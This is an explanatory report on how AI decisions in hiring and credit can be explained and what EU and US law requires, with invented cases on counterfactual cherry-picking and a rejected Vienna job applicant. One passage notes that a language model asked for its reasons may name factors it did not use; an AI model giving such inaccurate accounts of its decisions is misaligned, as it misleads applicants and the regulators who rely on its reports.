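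Others prefer contrastive explanations. According to earlier work that Jain and colleagues cite, these make people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. When Jain and colleagues' fact-checker gave arguments for both verdicts, people did about as well as without help. Simply showing people a model's top two answers worked better in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). It raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and didn't significantly change it when the model was wrong.

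A related idea is recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different result. A rejected loan applicant can act on "you would have qualified with a smaller loan" without understanding the model. The advice is useful only if the applicant can make the change and the lender keeps using the same model.

Evidence that showing uncertainty helps people is mixed. Marusich and colleagues report that it improved people's decisions in one of their earlier experiments. But in the fact-checking study, people relied too much on verdicts shown with a confidence score, even though the scores were fairly accurate and were low for all of those verdicts.

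Finally, developers can use models that are interpretable by design. These base their output on a few measures with known meanings, so the calculation itself is the explanation. *Responsible development of clinical speech AI* argues for this approach in medicine, using a small set of speech measures that researchers have validated individually. The loss of accuracy was large for detecting Parkinson's disease from speech but small for the fake-speech detector with phonetic slots.

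Being able to read such a model may not be enough for people to judge its answers well. Mishra and colleagues describe a study of a model that first predicts readable concepts and then bases its answer on them. Seeing the concepts made people agree with the model more but didn't make them more accurate. Their agreement reflected the model's performance only when they could correct the concepts.

*Towards Dys-XAI* (2026) explains a speech model's score for the severity of a speech disorder by playing the training recordings that influenced it. Clinicians already judge speech by comparing it with typical examples, so they can listen to these recordings and judge for themselves instead of reading a heat map. The choice of recordings depends on influence estimates, which can be wrong.

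### When a provider can choose the explanation

A decision usually has several possible explanations, which can conflict. For example, deletion and Shapley values gave "good" opposite scores in the phrase "not good". A provider that computes both can report whichever looks better.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows how a provider can hide such a choice. In an invented example, a model refuses a woman a loan, and either of two changes to her application would reverse the decision. All values run from 0 to 1.

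| Change that would get her the loan | Number of changes | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income up by 0.3 and loan size down by 0.4 | 2 | √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 |

If the rule is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, the provider must tell her about gender. If the rule is to report the one with the smallest distance, the provider tells her about income and loan size. Both rules sound reasonable, and the provider can look at the results before announcing its rule. The second explanation is true, since those changes would get her the loan, but it leaves out the best evidence that the model discriminates. An auditor who sees the possible explanations and the stated rule would find nothing wrong.

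To prevent this, the provider could commit to a rule before seeing any cases and disclose all the explanations it computed. Better still, the applicant or an independent expert could choose changes to the input and rerun the model. In this example, a single run with only the gender changed would reveal the problem. Someone who suspects that a speech model marked them down for their accent could ask for a similar test with the same words in a different accent, though they may not have a legal right to it.

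## What laws and regulators can require

Legal duties to explain an AI system usually require documentation of how the system works, or the reasons behind one decision. Regulators could also demand evidence about a model's internal mechanism, such as the result of a patching experiment, but none of the duties below explicitly requires it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Article 13 requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to make the system transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and any features that help explain the output.

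Good documentation would probably satisfy this requirement. Article 13 doesn't require the provider to trace a circuit inside the model. For a system that scores job interviews, the manual could explain what a score of 58 means, how often the system makes mistakes with different groups of speakers, and when a recruiter shouldn't rely on it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were late. Regulators presume that a provider that follows an official standard complies with the matching rule. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.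 Providers therefore have no official standard for what counts as interpretable output.

A provider that puts a system on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling it after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the provider doesn't significantly change the design.

Article 86 of the Act also gives individuals the right to ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies even when a human made the final decision.

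It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, doesn't postpone Article 86, so formally the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A court may have to decide whether any hiring system is legally high-risk before then. A deployer could argue that none is, while an applicant could reply that the Act already lists hiring as a high-risk use.

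### Inferring emotion from a voice

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice, but not from written text. It also counts job applicants as part of the workplace, but not a call centre's customers. A call centre can therefore use a model to label callers as angry, but not to label its staff that way.

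Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act's transparency rules have required deployers to tell people about emotion recognition where it is legal, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Deployers don't have to explain why the model chose a particular label.

To enforce the ban, an inspector has to find out whether a model uses emotion. The inspector could play an interview model the same answer in a calm voice and an irritated one, then compare the scores. This would be better evidence than a probe that detects irritation in the model's activations, because audio-language models can represent a speaker's tone without using it. It is unclear whether the ban covers a model that never outputs an emotion but has learned from past hiring decisions to give cheerful voices higher scores.

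### The logic of an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already applies to many of these decisions. If a decision relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

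An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently indicated the opposite.

A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought CK should receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that produce the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check the explanation.

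The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. A company has to explain its system even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

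An explanation must be faithful to satisfy the words "actually applied" and short to satisfy "concise". As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, a short explanation of a large model can't be perfectly faithful. A practical way around this problem is to tell people how different data would have changed the result. For example, "With two more years at your address, you would have passed" is short, and a company can check it by running the model again, but it doesn't reveal how the model reached its answer.

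The Vienna court had also asked whether CK should receive enough information to verify the explanation, because otherwise a company could give a false one. The Court of Justice didn't grant a general right to verify explanations, but people can check their own data. If a company says the rest of the information contains trade secrets, it must show the material to a data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

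Having a person sign off on each decision does not necessarily free a company from the duty. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. An EU directive has gone further for consumer credit since 20 November 2026. Borrowers can request an explanation and a human review whenever assessing their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

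### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant specific reasons on request, if it hasn't already done so. Under Regulation B, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

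The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who just passed, or furthest below all applicants. The two can give different answers, as in this invented example:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 40 |
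| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 22 |
| Payment history | 45 | 50 | 70 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is in length of residence (15 points) relative to people who just passed, but in payment history (25 points) relative to all applicants. The comparison group plays the same role as the reference input in an attribution. If a scorecard adds up points and a missing factor gets its average score, comparing the applicant with all applicants gives the Shapley values.

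A language model that reads a whole application doesn't assign separate points to each factor. The lender would have to estimate each factor's effect, for instance by changing the application and running the model again. The interpretation allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but without points the lender has no such results to compare them with. Asking the model for its reasons would be risky, because it may name factors it didn't use.

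The duty to give reasons is still in force, although the CFPB has withdrawn guidance about it. In two circulars, from 2022 and 2023, the bureau had said the duty also applies to "black-box" models. The law-firm blog post *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), from Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, criticised the bureau's "overt suspicion towards AI". The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other documents. The withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), didn't dispute their content. The bureau also amended Regulation B in 2026, but none of the main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* affects the duty to give reasons.

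Colorado will add its own requirements on 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). Seeing the data would help a customer spot an error, but it wouldn't show which data led to the refusal.

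### Bank supervisors and language models

Bank supervisors mainly look at whether a bank understands and controls its own models. In April 2026, three US agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced their guidance on this. The new guidance covers validating models bought from vendors, but it sets no enforceable standards, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026). It also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving", as Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk* notes.

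Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report that lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI. In the same report, the OCC says that banks may consider using more generative AI for "material financial decisions".

In November, the OCC gave bank examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The campaign group Better Markets complained that the framework ignores the risk that models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

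### What would satisfy each duty

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | What would satisfy it | What the methods can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | From December 2027 for hiring and credit | Documentation of the system | Error rates for different groups, known failures |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Unclear | The AI's role and the main elements of one decision | The score and how the deployer used it, reruns with changed inputs |
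| GDPR, Article 15 | In force | The procedure and principles applied to one person's data | Reruns with changed data |
| Regulation B | In force | The main factors behind one refusal | Attributions, checked by reruns |
| US guidance on model risk | Not enforceable, excludes generative AI | Documentation and validation | Tests on new data |

Most of these duties call for methods that need only the model's inputs and outputs. Probes, patches and circuits could help test a disputed explanation. For example, if a lender says its model ignored an applicant's address, a patching experiment could provide evidence against that claim.

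### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman in Vienna applies for a job and answers questions in an automated interview. A recogniser transcribes her answers, and an audio-language model scores them from the transcript and the recording. The employer rejects everyone who scores below 65, and she gets 58.

A job applicant can ask for her recording, transcript and score under the GDPR. Because the employer relies on the score to reject people, this is probably an automated decision, which would also entitle her to an explanation, a human review and a chance to contest the result. If a recruiter had weighed the score along with other evidence, she might have to rely on Article 86 of the EU AI Act for an explanation, and the status of that article is unclear.

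The transcript shows that the recogniser wrote "I left the team" when she said "I led the team". The employer could correct the mistake and run the model again, and could also test whether her accent mattered. The results might look like this:

| Version of the interview | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 58 |
| Transcript corrected | 63 |
| Transcript corrected, same words re-recorded in her own accent | 63 |
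| Transcript corrected, same words re-recorded in a different accent | 68 |

The third version is a control, which shows that re-recording alone didn't change the score. The fourth suggests that her accent made the difference between passing and failing. But a new voice differs in more than accent, so the employer should repeat the test with several voices.

But the employer could stop after the second test and tell her that she would have failed even with a perfect transcript. That would be true, and it might satisfy a court, because the court in CK's case didn't say who chooses which data to vary. She wants to know whether she was rejected because of her accent, but she has no clear right to make the employer test that.

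There are practical obstacles too. The employer may rent the system from a vendor and see only the scores. The vendor may have updated the model since the interview, so a rerun might test a different model. If the vendor claims a trade secret, an authority or court has to assess the claim, which can take years. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't given CK enough information, and the Court of Justice didn't rule until 2025.

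Even a complete set of reruns wouldn't show how her accent lowered the score. The model might respond to the accent directly, or to something else in her voice that changes with it. Internal methods could help separate these possibilities, but none of these laws clearly requires the employer or the vendor to use them.

In the United States, a job applicant can't rely on Regulation B because it covers credit, not jobs, though some states and cities have their own rules on AI in hiring.

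### Explanations or tests?

Supporters of mandatory explanations argue that people can't challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it, and the Court of Justice relied on this argument in CK's case. Better Markets wants lenders to explain every credit refusal that involves AI. A duty to name the real reasons also gives lenders an incentive to avoid models they can't explain.

Critics doubt that the explanations are worth much. SmarterArticles describes research from 2026 in which a legal scholar, Łukasz Górski, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three researchers in Germany argue that people can't use popular explanation methods to find out whether a decision about them was wrong. User studies also suggest that explanations often make people trust wrong answers. Regulators could instead require tests before release, independent audits and appeals to a human.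 Tests on many applicants can reveal discrimination that no single explanation would show, such as a model rejecting far more women than equally qualified men.

But a test of the whole system may reveal little about one person. Suppose an audit finds that an accent lowers interview scores by an average of 0.5 points. Nine out of ten speakers could lose nothing while the tenth loses five points, enough to matter to the applicant in Vienna. Test results also have little force unless the law attaches consequences to them. Since July 2026, Regulation B has no longer recognised disparate impact, so a lender doesn't violate it merely because a neutral rule has worse results for one group.

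Cost is also disputed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement delayed the problem without solving it. Audits cost money too, so replacing explanations with tests wouldn't remove this objection.

Regulators can require both, and Better Markets also asks for independent audits of lending models. Regulators could also give applicants a legal right to choose a few changes to the input and see the results, to guard against cherry-picking. Rerunning one interview costs little, but the number of reruns would have to be limited so that applicants couldn't use them to learn how to game the system.

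### Evidence from inside the model

Some AI developers already use evidence from inside their models when they test them, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The explanation duties described here don't require such evidence. It is unclear whether any bank or employer has given a regulator similar evidence about a particular decision. Many couldn't, because they use a vendor's model and don't have access to its activations.

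Outsiders can usually check this evidence only if the developer releases the model's weights. Otherwise, they have to trust the developer's account.

Regulators can see more. Under the GDPR, a data-protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its work. Article 74 of the AI Act lets authorities obtain the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to check compliance and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. To investigate what happened inside the model in the Vienna interview case, an authority would also need the trained weights, the original recording and someone who can run the experiments.
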